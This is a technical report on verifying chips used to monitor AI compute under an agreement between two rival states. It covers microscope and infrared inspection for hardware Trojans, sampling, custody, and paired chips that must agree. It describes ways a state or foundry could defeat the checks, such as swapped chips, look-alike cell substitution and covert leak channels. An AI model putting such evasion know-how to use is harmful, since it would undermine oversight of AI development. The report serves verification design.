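The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists the same times at the slower setting for a 130-nanometre chip of this size. At 100 microseconds per pixel, the longest scan would take almost 31 days. Contacts in SKY130 are 170 nanometres wide, so they would be three or four pixels across in the middle row of the table and 17 in the bottom row. Inspectors could scan the whole chip at a moderate setting and use the finest one only on places that look suspicious.

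The next step is to stitch the images together. Puschner and colleagues used MIST, a program from the US standards institute NIST. Neighbouring images overlap, so MIST can work out where each one belongs by lining up the features they share.

The stitched picture must then line up with the layout. An image taken from the back of the chip is mirrored, so a cell 250 micrometres from the left edge of a 1,000-micrometre layout appears 250 micrometres from the right edge. Stitching errors also distort the picture. Suppose each pixel covers 20 nanometres, so the chip should be 50,000 pixels wide, but the top edge of the stitched picture measures 50,020. Software that used the same scale everywhere would look for cells in the far top corner 400 nanometres from where they appear, which is enough to miss a contact completely. Puschner and colleagues found a similar distortion, which made the chip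 appear as a slight trapezoid, and corrected it by matching all four corners of the picture to the layout.

Some local errors remain. The instructions for *ChipSuite*, the Puschner team's open software, tell users to look at about every fifth image, note how far the layout's outlines are from the visible cells, and enter the corrections in a table. They advise against spending more than a day on fine-tuning. The software then uses the corrected outlines to cut out a small picture of each cell and labels it with the cell type the layout gives for that position.

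### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

Puschner and colleagues tested whether this comparison could find small changes. They used four research chips that Moos had designed during his doctorate, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. A red team made ten changes to each chip at random positions, and a blue team had to find them.

The red team couldn't alter finished chips, so it altered the layouts, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. In four places per chip, it replaced a working cell in the layout file with a filler cell. To the blue team, this looked as if the foundry had added a cell to an empty space. In six other places, the red team replaced a working cell's label with the label of a different cell of the same size.

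The blue team looked for added cells by searching for contacts, which show up as bright dots. The filler cells in these chips contained almost nothing, so a cluster of dots in a space marked as filler was suspicious. Filler cells with capacitors do have contacts, so inspectors would have to treat them as ordinary cells.

To find replaced cells, the blue team chose one picture of each cell type as a template and compared every other cell with the same label against it. If the chip had a NOR gate where the file had a NAND gate, the picture of that gate should differ from the NAND template. For similar-looking cells, the software also compared the pattern of contacts alone.

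| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area in square millimetres | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
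| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells. The three it missed were all replaced cells at 28 nanometres. It also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. At a minute each, a person could review them in less than nine hours.

Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The researchers expect better results from a clean room and from microscopes built for photographing chips.

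This is encouraging evidence for the older processes that the two states would probably use, but thirty changes at the three larger sizes is a small sample. A method that missed one change in ten would still find all thirty about 4 percent of the time. The test also covered only cells, so it doesn't show how well inspectors would find altered wiring. A complete check would also take much longer. At the microscope speed of the 90-nanometre test, photographing 14 layers of a 4-square-millimetre chip would take about 38 days, compared with 11 days at the faster settings.

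The template method compares cells only with other cells on the same chip, so it would miss a change the foundry had made identically to every copy of a cell. This weakness matters more between rivals. Inspectors should therefore also compare one copy of each cell type with its drawing in the process kit, which is little extra work because there are only a few dozen types.

*Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, contains the images and simplified layouts with only cell outlines and anonymous labels. The comparison works with these simplified layouts, so the cell outlines that ICsprout has released would be enough to check its chips for added or swapped cells.

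A second chip can help inspectors tell real changes from false alarms. A change in the masks will appear at the same place on every chip made from them, while dust will fall somewhere else. If two 28-nanometre chips each gave 360 false alarms, scattered at random among 1.47 million cells, the chance that even one cell would be flagged on both chips is less than one in ten. However, some false alarms come from how the cell itself looks and could recur, so inspectors should photograph any cell flagged on both chips at the finest setting before they accuse anyone.

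Inspectors can miss some replaced cells and still detect a Trojan, because a Trojan usually involves several cells and they need to find only one. If they missed each replaced cell half the time, independently, a Trojan with ten replaced cells would escape about once in a thousand inspections. It could escape more often if certain cells are hard to tell apart even in good images, because the misses would then not be independent.

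### Cells that look alike from behind

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, published in March 2026, to find out whether poor images or the cells themselves had caused the misses. Their method compares only the positions of contacts. (They call these vias.) It has three steps:

1. The program takes 50 copies of each cell type, lines them up and keeps the contacts that appear in most of them. This averages out dust and noise. A person then checks the resulting pattern. Fewer than 10 percent of the patterns needed correction.
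2. For each pair of cell types, the program lays one pattern over the other in the position that gives the most matches. Two contacts match if the distance between them is less than half the smallest spacing of features in that process.
3. The program calculates a score from 0, for identical patterns, to 1, for patterns with nothing in common:

score = unmatched contacts ÷ (matched pairs + unmatched contacts)

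For example, Dorschel and colleagues compare two versions of an OR gate with different drive strengths. The first has 13 contacts and the second has 15. Twelve pairs match, leaving one unmatched contact in the first and three in the second. The score is 4 ÷ (12 + 4), or 0.25.

The main analysis compared only cells that have the same width but perform different logic. A cell of a different width would not fit in the same space, and swapping two cells with the same logic would not change what the chip computes.

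| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.65 | 0.626 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Pairs with identical patterns | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Replaced cells missed by the original method | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Replaced cells missed by the new method | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| False alarms about replaced cells, original method | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| False alarms about replaced cells, new method | 30 | More than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

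Most cells are easy to tell apart in all four libraries, but those in the 28-nanometre library are clearly more alike. If two cells look identical in the images, inspectors cannot tell which one a chip contains.

The new method found all the replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed at 28 nanometres. So poor images and the older method accounted for at least part of the problem. But the new method raised more than 5,000 false alarms at 65 nanometres, partly because it misclassified bright blemishes as contacts. Inspectors could run both methods, since a laptop can handle all the calculations. The new method took about a day at 28 nanometres, including a few hours of manual checks, and much less for the larger sizes.

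Better microscopes would reduce noise, but they cannot distinguish cells whose contacts are in the same places. Photographing the lowest wiring layer from the front would help distinguish some similar pairs, but not all, and would take more work. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse on more advanced processes, where layouts are more regular, but they examined only one 28-nanometre library, so they have not established a trend.

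### Leaving the look-alikes out of the design

The states can prevent such swaps by finding the look-alike pairs of cells in each library before synthesis and forbidding the synthesis program to use either cell of a pair. The program then builds the same logic from other cells. The foundry still has the forbidden cells in its kit, but none resembles a cell in the design closely enough to replace it unnoticed.

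Dorschel and colleagues measured how excluding the cells in the identical pairs affected a 28-nanometre layout of the Ibex processor designed to run at 50 MHz. The five pairs involve nine cell types, because one type belongs to two pairs. Each type came in eight variants, so they excluded 72 cells. The chip's area grew by 0.013 percent, its power use by 0.022 percent and its signal delays by 0.047 percent, and a slow verification chip could tolerate far larger increases.

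It would be safer to also exclude nearly identical pairs. When Dorschel and colleagues tested their method on all the real copies of the ten most similar pairs in each library, it missed almost no swaps at 90 nanometres from the second pair onwards. At 65 nanometres, where no two patterns were identical, it still missed about half the swaps for two of the ten pairs. The states could set a minimum score and exclude any pair below it. Flip-flops would be hard to leave out of a design, but they posed little risk in these four libraries.

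The building state would exclude the forbidden cells in its synthesis settings, and inspectors could confirm this by searching the final netlist for them. The equivalence check would need no changes.

A foundry could also design its cells to be easy to tell apart. Dorschel and colleagues suggest a layout rule that no two cell types may have the same pattern of contacts. If the two states draw their own libraries, they could adopt this rule. With 30 cell types, they would have at most 435 pairs to compare.

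None of the four libraries in the data was an open one that the states might use at 130 or 180 nanometres. There appears to be no published test of look-alike cells in SkyWater's, GlobalFoundries' or IHP's library. The older processes may well do better than the 28-nanometre one, but size does not reliably predict how an individual library will do, since the 90-nanometre library had an identical pair and the 65-nanometre one did not.

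The states could fill this gap without opening a chip. The score depends only on the positions of contacts, which a program can read from the cells' shapes in a kit, so anyone could calculate the scores for the three Western kits. For ICsprout's process, either the foundry would have to supply the shapes or inspectors would have to recover the contact positions from photographs of a test chip. Dorschel and colleagues mention an earlier study of a 55-nanometre library that found no identical patterns but many similar ones. ICsprout's library may be different, so it needs its own test.

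### Changes that these images cannot rule out

A foundry could also change a transistor's doping without altering any visible shape. Ordinary images would miss this change, but voltage-contrast imaging can reveal it because differently doped regions charge differently under the electron beam and so differ in brightness.

Excluding look-alikes protects only against a foundry that chooses replacements from its published kit. Dorschel and colleagues state that no practical defence exists against a foundry with unrestricted control over manufacture. A state that builds the chip at a foundry it directs could have that control, so the two rivals cannot treat a clean inspection as proof that a chip has no Trojan.

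Inspection would still make cheating much harder. The simplest way to add a Trojan is to put extra cells in empty space, and the blue team found all 16 added cells, even at 28 nanometres. A foundry that wanted to avoid detection would have to develop special cells or doping steps, get them to work on a production line and stop the engineers involved from talking. The agreement should define a clean result as "no unexplained differences in the layers examined" and require inspectors to list those layers, along with any areas that dust or damage hid.

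## Choosing which chips to inspect and who may look

Electron-microscope inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors have to open some chips and draw conclusions about the ones installed in data centres. The number they need to open depends on how the state building the chips might cheat. Their conclusions hold for the installed chips only if nobody swaps those chips later.

### How many chips to open

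Suppose inspectors pick each chip with probability p, and the building state has hidden n altered chips in the stock. One altered chip escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that inspectors pick at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Aarne and Petrie propose extensive tests on a small random sample of finished devices, for example 1 in 1,000. If the stock contained 1,000 altered devices, the sample would include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. (Their footnote mistakenly calls this the chance of picking none.)

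| Altered chips in the stock | Chance of picking at least one if inspectors open 1 in 1,000 | Chance if they open 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.99% |

Sampling works much better against cheating that requires many compromised devices than against cheating that requires only a few. Aarne and Petrie note that breaking limits on AI development would take a large number of compromised devices, while copying a powerful model out of the protected system might take only one. A sample of 1 in 1,000 devices would almost never include that device.

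The 63 percent chance also depends on every sampled chip getting a test that would reveal the change. Aarne and Petrie would allow inspectors to limit the most expensive steps, such as thorough imaging, to part of the sample. If inspectors imaged one in ten of the sampled chips, the chance of finding a change that only imaging can reveal would fall to about 10 percent.

The states can also base the number of chips they open on the amount of cheating they want to detect. Suppose a country has a million verification chips and alters 1 percent of them to hide a training run on 10,000 AI chips. If inspectors open 299 chips at random, the probability that they miss every altered chip is 0.99^299, or just under 5 percent, so they have 95 percent confidence of finding at least one. If a tenth as many chips were altered, inspectors would have to open about ten times as many for the same confidence.

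The size of the stock hardly changes the number of samples needed. With 10,000 chips, of which 100 are altered, inspectors would need 294 samples instead of 299. Imperfect inspection has a larger effect. If inspectors recognised an altered chip only nine times in ten, a little below the detection rate in the Puschner team's test, they would need 332 samples.

### Altered masks and swapped chips

Hardware-level attacks by states can affect many chips in a batch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a backdoor across an entire production run as a more serious threat than a state's attempts to edit or probe individual chips. If the foundry alters a mask, every chip printed with it carries the change, so thoroughly inspecting one chip could be enough to detect it. In practice, inspectors might open 28 SKY130 chips, enough to photograph all 14 layers twice.

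A mask usually holds many copies of a small chip. A modern printing machine exposes an area of up to about 26 by 33 millimetres at once, which has room for around 200 copies of a 4-square-millimetre chip. If a foundry altered just one copy, only 0.5 percent of the chips would carry the change. Inspectors would need to sample 598 chips at random to have 95 percent confidence of finding an altered one, but 200 chips, one from each position on the mask, would certainly include one. The foundry could also use a second set of masks on only a few wafers, so inspectors should take chips from every wafer.

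Inspectors can cover both cases with the same 200 chips. A 200-millimetre wafer holds roughly 7,000 chips of this size, so a batch of 25 wafers would yield about 175,000. Inspectors could take eight chips from each wafer, chosen so that the whole sample covers every mask position once. The building state could still alter one position on one wafer, and inspectors would have only a 4 percent chance of discovering it. But that would alter only about 35 chips, too few to hide a large training run.

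Swapped chips are harder to catch. The state building the chips could make substitutes with separate masks and slip them into the stock, so inspecting chips made from the original masks would reveal nothing about the substitutes. Inspectors would have to rely on random sampling, which would miss any swap made after the sample was drawn, however large the sample.

Microscope time limits how many chips inspectors can examine completely. Photographing all 14 layers would take 11 to 38 days per chip, as estimated earlier, so 299 chips would occupy one microscope for 9 to 31 years. If inspectors photographed only the cells, from the back, ten microscopes could finish all 299 chips in about 3 to 12 weeks. Inspectors could therefore photograph every layer on a few dozen chips and only the cells on a few hundred, but they could miss a swapped chip with altered wiring in the second group.

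### Infrared images of every chip

Inspectors could check every chip in stock if the method left the chips intact. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes such a method, which uses a modified digital camera. Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, and an ordinary camera sensor can still detect some of that light once its infrared filter is removed. Huang shines 1,070-nanometre light through the back of the chip. The light passes the transistors, reflects off the lowest metal layer and returns to the camera. Because the method works on a chip already soldered to a circuit board, inspectors can check the same chip that will go into service.

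The wavelength limits the detail to about 1 micrometre. A logic gate made at 28 nanometres is only about 0.8 micrometres tall, so Huang could not resolve individual gates. Older processes are easier to inspect because their cells are taller. Cells are 2.72 micrometres tall in SKY130's high-density library, and 3.92 and 5.04 micrometres tall in GlobalFoundries' two 180-nanometre libraries. Inspectors should be able to see rows of these cells and perhaps some of the larger individual cells, but not the contacts, gate strips or narrow wires inside them.

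Memory is a good target for this kind of inspection. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), a post on Huang's blog bunniestudios, explains that a designer could hide several kilobytes of memory behind a register that unlocks it only after receiving the right sequence of words. Software would probably never find it, and its power use would be indistinguishable from normal variation between chips. But even the smallest memory block is easy to see in infrared because it needs address decoders and amplifiers around it.

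Huang could also count the columns in the memories of the Baochip-1x, a 22-nanometre chip, and compare the count with the chip's published source. Someone at the foundry might still add a single row. Huang puts the overall odds of detecting an added row at about even, and says detection is probably possible at 22 nanometres and definitely possible on older processes. One row could hold a copy of a signing key, but the foundry would also have to hide the logic that uses it.

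Imaging is less certain to reveal small logic Trojans. According to Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an article on verifying chip supply chains, a trigger that recognises one 64-bit value needs more than 100 gates. A hundred of SKY130's smallest NAND cells would fill a square about 19 micrometres wide, which an infrared camera could resolve, but the camera might miss them if the foundry scattered them among the existing cells. Huang suggests measuring signal delays to force such gates close together, and designing the chip's self-test so that faking a correct answer takes a larger circuit. Neither infrared nor X-ray images show changes in doping.

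The equipment is cheap and fast. bunniestudios' *Automated Stitching of Chip Images* (2024) describes a machine that photographs a strip of silicon 0.8 millimetres wide at a time and joins the pictures. A chip 2 millimetres square would need about 15 pictures. At three minutes per chip, ten machines could photograph 100,000 chips in three weeks. *Open-IRIS*, an MIT thesis, describes a complete machine that costs less than $1,000, but its best resolution is 3.47 micrometres, too coarse to separate SKY130's rows of cells.

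The camera needs a clear view of the back of the chip. Some packages provide this, and Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* advertises one chosen for infrared inspection. But the tamper-proof enclosure would block the view, and opening it later could erase the signing key. Inspectors should take the pictures after the chip is on its board and immediately before they close the enclosure.

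They could photograph the sampled chips in infrared before sending them to the electron microscope. If a sampled chip then matched its layout, its infrared picture would become a reference for the others. Any chip that looked different from the reference would go to the microscope too.

### X-rays for a closer look

X-ray ptychography can show far more without stripping the chip. A narrow X-ray beam moves across the sample in overlapping spots while a detector records how the rays scatter. A computer reconstructs an image from these patterns and combines images from many angles into a three-dimensional map of the wires and transistors.

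The beam comes from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, and few exist. Huang reproduces images that Holler and colleagues made at the Swiss Light Source and published in 2017. The images had a resolution of about 15 nanometres, but the samples were tiny pieces cut from chips. Later versions of the method can scan a small region of an uncut chip.

| | Infrared through the back | X-ray ptychography |
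|---|---|---|
| Finest detail | About 1 micrometre | About 15 nanometres |
| Speed | Minutes for a small chip | Hours to days for a region well under a square millimetre |
| Equipment | Modified camera, infrared lamps and a motorised stage | Synchrotron |
| Visible at 130 to 180 nm | Memory blocks, pads, rows of cells and some large cells | Gates, contacts, wires and vias |
| Not visible | Contacts, narrow wires, upper wiring layers and doping | Doping |

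SKY130's contacts are more than ten times as wide as the finest detail in the X-ray images. Inspectors could in principle check every connection on a 130 or 180 nanometre chip, but scanning a whole chip, let alone hundreds, would take too long. X-ray imaging is suited to checking a disputed spot on one chip, since both sides can examine it again. Strong X-rays can damage transistors, so the states would have to test the chip before returning it to service.

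### Custody from wafer to installation

Even a perfect inspection cannot rule out someone swapping the chip afterwards. Flashbots reports that up to ten parties may handle a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery.

Commercial chips can carry an electronic serial number. nacicankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes a scheme in which each company signs that number as it passes the chip on, leaving a record from the factory to the data centre. The industry has only partly adopted such schemes, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market*. These schemes would be weaker under a treaty, because a foundry acting on its government's orders could write the same number into two chips.

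Both states should therefore keep physical control of the chips. They could both seal every container and account for every die on every wafer, including faulty ones. Aarne and Petrie would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Otherwise, the building state could declare good chips faulty and use them to practise tampering.

Once the chip is installed and has generated its secret signing key, inspectors can record the matching public key. A substitute would then need that secret key to pass as the original. Aarne and Petrie also propose a registry of devices, random visits to check that each device is in place and undamaged, and logs, with the owner required to explain any period without power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this approach to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A state may be able to break into its own chips, but the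 attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find.

### Overseeing production

Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international body, the main member states or both watch production through cameras and staff on site, for instance one person from each bloc. Machines could be locked to the agreed design, so that a representative would have to authorise any change. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip, and a random draw would decide which chips went to which test centre. Sealed packaging would protect them in transit.

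Aarne and Petrie also propose paying security researchers and intelligence agencies to try to defeat these arrangements. The procedures would be public because the most likely attackers, the member states, would know them anyway. Aarne and Petrie expect that even an imperfect version would make corrupting production harder than other attacks.

Some of these measures would be less effective between two rivals that each make their chips at home. Background checks on factory staff, meant partly to find links to intelligence agencies, would help little if the government itself ordered the cheating. Locked machines would not stop the state from making chips on another production line. Aarne and Petrie also suggest giving each customer a random selection of devices, so that nobody could buy up an altered batch. Here the state making the chips is also the customer. A random draw could still decide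 which data centre gets each chip, but the state could find the altered ones by sending the Trojan's trigger to all its chips.

On-site observers would still be useful, especially since one batch of 25 wafers might supply all of a country's data centres. They could follow that batch from the first mask to the last seal. A state may also be more willing to admit its rival's staff to an old 130-nanometre line than to its most advanced factory.

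### Drawing the sample and settling disputes

The order of events matters as much as the number of chips:

1. The two states finish checking the layout. Before the foundry makes its masks, the building state publishes a hash of the layout file and deposits a sealed copy.
2. The foundry makes the whole batch. Observers record each chip's wafer and mask position, and both states seal the containers.
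3. The states draw the sample by combining secret random numbers, as they would for the layout program's seed.
4. Each draw picks three chips from the same wafer and mask position. One goes to the inspecting state's laboratory, one to a laboratory the building state accepts, and one stays under both seals as a reserve.
5. Each laboratory publishes its results, including the areas it could not examine.

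Depositing the file early prevents the building state from looking for a better-fitting layout after a chip fails, and the inspecting state from claiming a mismatch by using the wrong file. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* describes using hashes and signatures to bind design files and manufacturing records to finished chips. But a hash can prove only that the file is unchanged, so inspectors still need images to show that the foundry used it.

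The two states have to wait until the chips are finished and sealed before drawing the sample to inspect. If the foundry knew the sample in advance, it could make those chips correctly and alter the rest. Drawing the sample jointly also prevents either state from choosing it alone.

Each state will trust its own laboratory most, which is a problem when one laboratory reports a Trojan. Flashbots warns that inspectors cannot tie images from a destroyed chip to that chip, so a dishonest laboratory could frame the manufacturer. If the alleged change is in the masks, the two sides can test the accusation on the reserve chip. The accusing laboratory gives the exact position and layer of the mismatch, and both sides open the reserve together and photograph the same place. An altered mask would have left the same change there. If the reserve shows no change, the reported mismatch could come from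 dust, damage during preparation, a swapped chip or a false report.

The states would then need more evidence before either accused the other. They could draw more chips from the same wafer and keep the rest out of service in the meantime. If infrared screening flagged a chip as unusual, they should X-ray it before anyone cuts it open, so that both laboratories can study it intact.

A laboratory can also miss a Trojan through carelessness, or hide one. Flashbots proposes sending some approved chips to a second verifier, chosen at random, and secretly adding deliberately faulty chips to the queue. Whoever adds the faulty chips records their identities in advance to prove later that they were tests. The duty to publish matters too. In slides for a 2024 talk hosted by the Chaos Computer Club, Huang says that public companies that do check their chips keep quiet about problems because disclosure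 is bad for business. A government might keep quiet for diplomatic reasons.

### Neutral verifiers and levels of assurance

Ilhan and colleagues argue for neutral verification authorities and for ways to share manufacturing data without exposing confidential details. They propose both because the chip industry's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to establish what a factory has done. Such an authority could compare a chip with cell drawings that a company such as ICsprout did not want to publish.

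Petrie and colleagues doubted that all the major powers could ever agree on a neutral inspector. Agreement would be easier if the inspector had only limited jobs, such as storing the sealed layout and reserve chips, witnessing the draw and operating the microscope in a dispute. Neither state would have to take the inspector's word that a chip is clean, because each could inspect its own samples.

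Ilhan and colleagues also recommend putting the most assurance effort into chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. A verification chip that guards a large training cluster would deserve more scrutiny than one in a small data centre. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* instead describes a method that sorts chips by how suspicious they look. Most pass a quick automated test, a few go to human reviewers, and fewer still get a full forensic examination.

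The two approaches can work together. For a batch of 175,000 verification chips, the states might agree on these levels:

| Chips | Examination | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| All | Infrared image and ordinary factory tests | Find hidden memory, large additions and chips of a different design |
| About 300, covering every wafer and mask position | Electron-microscope images of the cells | Find added or replaced cells if at least 1 percent of chips have them |
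| 28 | Electron-microscope images of every layer | Find changes to the masks, including the wiring |
| Any disputed chip | X-ray scan, then joint opening | Settle whether the reported change exists |

The states could open more chips for the data centres that worry them most. Silicon is cheap at these sizes, so laboratory time would limit how many they could open.

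## Running the two foundries' chips against each other

Inspecting several hundred chips would take weeks or months and could still miss changes that don't show up in images. The two states could rely less on inspection by putting one chip from each foundry into every verification device. Both chips would receive the same inputs, and the device would release a result only if their outputs matched. If chip A contained a Trojan that undercounted arithmetic operations, its total would differ from chip B's, and the device would withhold the result even if inspectors had missed the Trojan.

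### Two chips that must agree

Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which each bloc designs and makes its own chip to a common specification, and the device locks down if the outputs differ. They think this would work best with only two blocs. Other countries could trust the device too, if they believed the two blocs were not colluding. A second chip would raise the cost, but Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could survive if the device added, say, 10 percent to the AI chip's price instead of 5.

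The arrangement protects both states. Suppose the device is in state A's data centre and reports whether a training run stayed under an agreed limit. A Trojan in chip A could change "over" to "under", but chip B would still produce "over". A Trojan in chip B could add part of state A's model to the report, but chip A would not produce the extra bits. In both cases the outputs would differ, so the device would release neither.

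*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares this approach to lock-step processors, which run the same instructions side by side in safety-critical equipment to catch faults. It also suggests using three processors from different makers and letting them vote. (The text gives the voting rule as "¾", but with three processors it presumably means two out of three.)

| Arrangement | A false result gets out if | The device stops if |
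|---|---|---|
| One chip | That chip is corrupt | That chip fails |
| Two chips that must agree | Both give the same false result | The chips disagree |
| Three chips, with two votes needed | Any two give the same false result | No two chips agree |

A third chip keeps the device working when one chip fails, but it weakens the protection against collusion. State A would have to trust that the third maker was not secretly working with B, because their two chips could outvote A's.

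### Matching inputs and a trusted comparator

The comparison works only if both chips receive the same inputs in the same order. An event may reach one chip a clock tick before the other, as with any signal that crosses between clocks. Suppose the chips report a count every hour and an event arrives exactly on the hour. Chip A might include it and report 5,001 events, while chip B counts it in the next hour and reports 5,000. A small input circuit could prevent this by assigning each event to an hour before it reaches either chip. Both states would have to trust that circuit, because if it dropped events, both chips would report the same false count.

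Random numbers need similar care because each chip's noise source produces different bits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) solves this for a related device with a coin-flip protocol, the same commit-and-reveal method the two states could use to choose the layout program's seed. The device can prepare these numbers in bulk, so the protocol doesn't slow it down.

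Each chip should have its own signing key, and inspectors should accept only statements that carry both signatures. If the chips shared a key, chip A could leak it to its owner, who could then forge statements without the device. The device would compare the text of the chips' statements, since the signatures would differ.

Chip B could still hide a little of A's data in its signature, because many schemes allow several valid signatures for the same text. Under Ed25519, the signer is supposed to produce one particular signature, but A cannot confirm that chip B did so without knowing B's secret key. The states could avoid this with a scheme such as BLS, in which each text has only one valid signature for a given key.

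The comparator can be tiny. If the chips deliver their reports one bit at a time, an XOR gate can detect a difference, a flip-flop can store that result, and an AND gate can block the output from then on. This takes roughly 40 transistors, few enough to build from separate parts that both sides can examine and test one by one. Someone who reached the comparator could still connect chip A directly to the output, so Aarne and Petrie would put the comparator in an enclosure that both sides trust. They suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

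### What the equivalence proof adds

Two teams that each write their own RTL from a common specification will interpret some cases differently. For example, the specification might leave open whether a full counter stops or returns to zero. Two untampered chips could then produce matching outputs for years until the counter filled up.

The equivalence proof removes such false alarms if the shared RTL has no undefined values and both netlists match it. Two working chips that start in the same state and receive the same inputs must then give the same outputs. A mismatch points to a hardware fault, tampering or a problem the proof doesn't cover, such as a bad memory block or a signal that arrived too late.

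The shared RTL can also help settle which chip was wrong. If the device has recorded its inputs, the two states can feed them into a simulation of the RTL and see which chip departed from it. With separately designed chips, each state could insist that its own reading of the specification was correct. The recorded inputs may contain the owner's secrets, so the simulation should run on an isolated computer in the owner's data centre.

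Some mismatches will be accidents, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit. If each chip made one such error every ten years, 100,000 devices with two chips each would report about 55 mismatches a day, so it would be impractical for a device to lock down at the first mismatch. The device could instead return both chips to the last state in which they agreed and repeat the calculation. An accidental bit flip would probably not recur, so inspectors could concentrate on mismatches that recurred.

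*Technical Options* also suggests running the verification logic on FPGAs and arranging it differently on each one. A foundry would find it hard to plant a Trojan in a particular gate if it did not know where that gate would be. The states could use equivalence checks to prove that every arrangement matches the shared RTL.

### Shared flaws, sabotage and leaks

If the shared RTL contains a flaw, both chips will have it. For example, the logic that reads incoming data might mishandle an overlong message. An attacker who sent one could take control of both chips in the same way, and the comparator would receive two identical false results.

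Chips with separate designs are less likely to fail together. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites a software scheme, N-Variant Systems, that runs deliberately different versions of a program and withholds the output until they agree, so an attacker needs a single input that defeats every version. The states could get some of this benefit by having two teams write the RTL separately and then running an equivalence check on the two designs. The check would expose differences between them before manufacture, though it would miss any mistake both teams made.

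Either state can also stop the device by causing its own chip's output to differ from the other chip's. *Technical Options* acknowledges that using several makers may increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages the AI chip's use. A verification chip reads the data that enters the AI chip, so State B could easily trigger the sabotage by hiding a signal in an ordinary request to a public chatbot. If every mismatch shut down the AI chip, B could disable many of A's data centres in a crisis.

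The states can greatly reduce this danger by designing the device so that it only withholds a statement when the chips' results don't match. The AI chips would keep working while inspectors investigated. If the agreement requires the device to enforce limits, a third chip would help, because one sabotaged chip could not outvote the other two.

Matching outputs do not rule out leaks by other routes. The comparator checks only output values, so chip B could signal A's secrets by delaying some results or varying its power use. It could also leak one bit through the comparison itself by deliberately giving a wrong result, since an observer would notice the missing output. *A system overview* cites work by Yen and Joye on devices that leak this way.

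The timing of such a failure can reveal more than one bit. Suppose the device issues a statement every minute and chip B spoils one a month. Its choice of which of the month's 43,200 statements to spoil conveys about 15 bits, so it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 17 months. If the device repeated failed calculations and sent its statements on a fixed schedule, outsiders would not see brief failures. The states should also agree on a maximum number of lasting failures.

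### Cankaya's case for separate hardware

In the draft *A system overview*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, advises against jointly trusted general-purpose processors and AI accelerators. Cankaya treats any chip that a state did not make at home as untrusted, even after inspection. A paired device largely fits this advice, because each state relies on its own chip. Cankaya would also replace jointly trusted electronics, such as the comparator, with optical parts that both sides can inspect.

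Cankaya and colleagues work out the details for a gateway on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. If state A owns the data centre and state B inspects it, the gateway works like this:

1. B's processor computes a hash of each group of data packets that passes through and sends the hashes towards B.
2. An optical splitter gives A a copy of the hashes. A has the original data, so it can recompute them and confirm that B's processor is sending nothing else.
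3. A's equipment receives the hashes and retransmits them on its own schedule, which removes any message hidden in their timing or in the light itself.
4. A second splitter shows B's processor what A's equipment sent, so A cannot change a hash unnoticed.

A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together. It contains no logic that could hide a Trojan, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope.

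The hashes commit A to a record of its traffic without revealing the traffic itself. Later, B picks some hashes at random, and A must supply the matching data to a sealed room inside A's data centre. At least three independently built computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party, then repeat the recorded AI work. A verdict leaves the room only if all of them agree.

This design scales up the paired device and uses different hardware and software in each computer. Cankaya would divide each computer into a small trusted part and fast AI chips that nobody has to trust. The trusted part gives the AI chips the inputs but not the result that A claimed, so a chip cannot fake a match without doing the calculation.

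Exact matching is harder for AI models than for a small verification chip, because rounding errors depend on the order in which an AI chip adds numbers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* finds that common programs for running models give repeatable results if the owner records the right information and the programs avoid certain operations. A commenter on the forum version of *A system overview* argues that training is much harder to repeat, and warns that a cheater could hide among false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore the alarms. Cankaya suggests starting with the running of finished models and acknowledges that the two sides still need a procedure for telling malfunctions from cheating.

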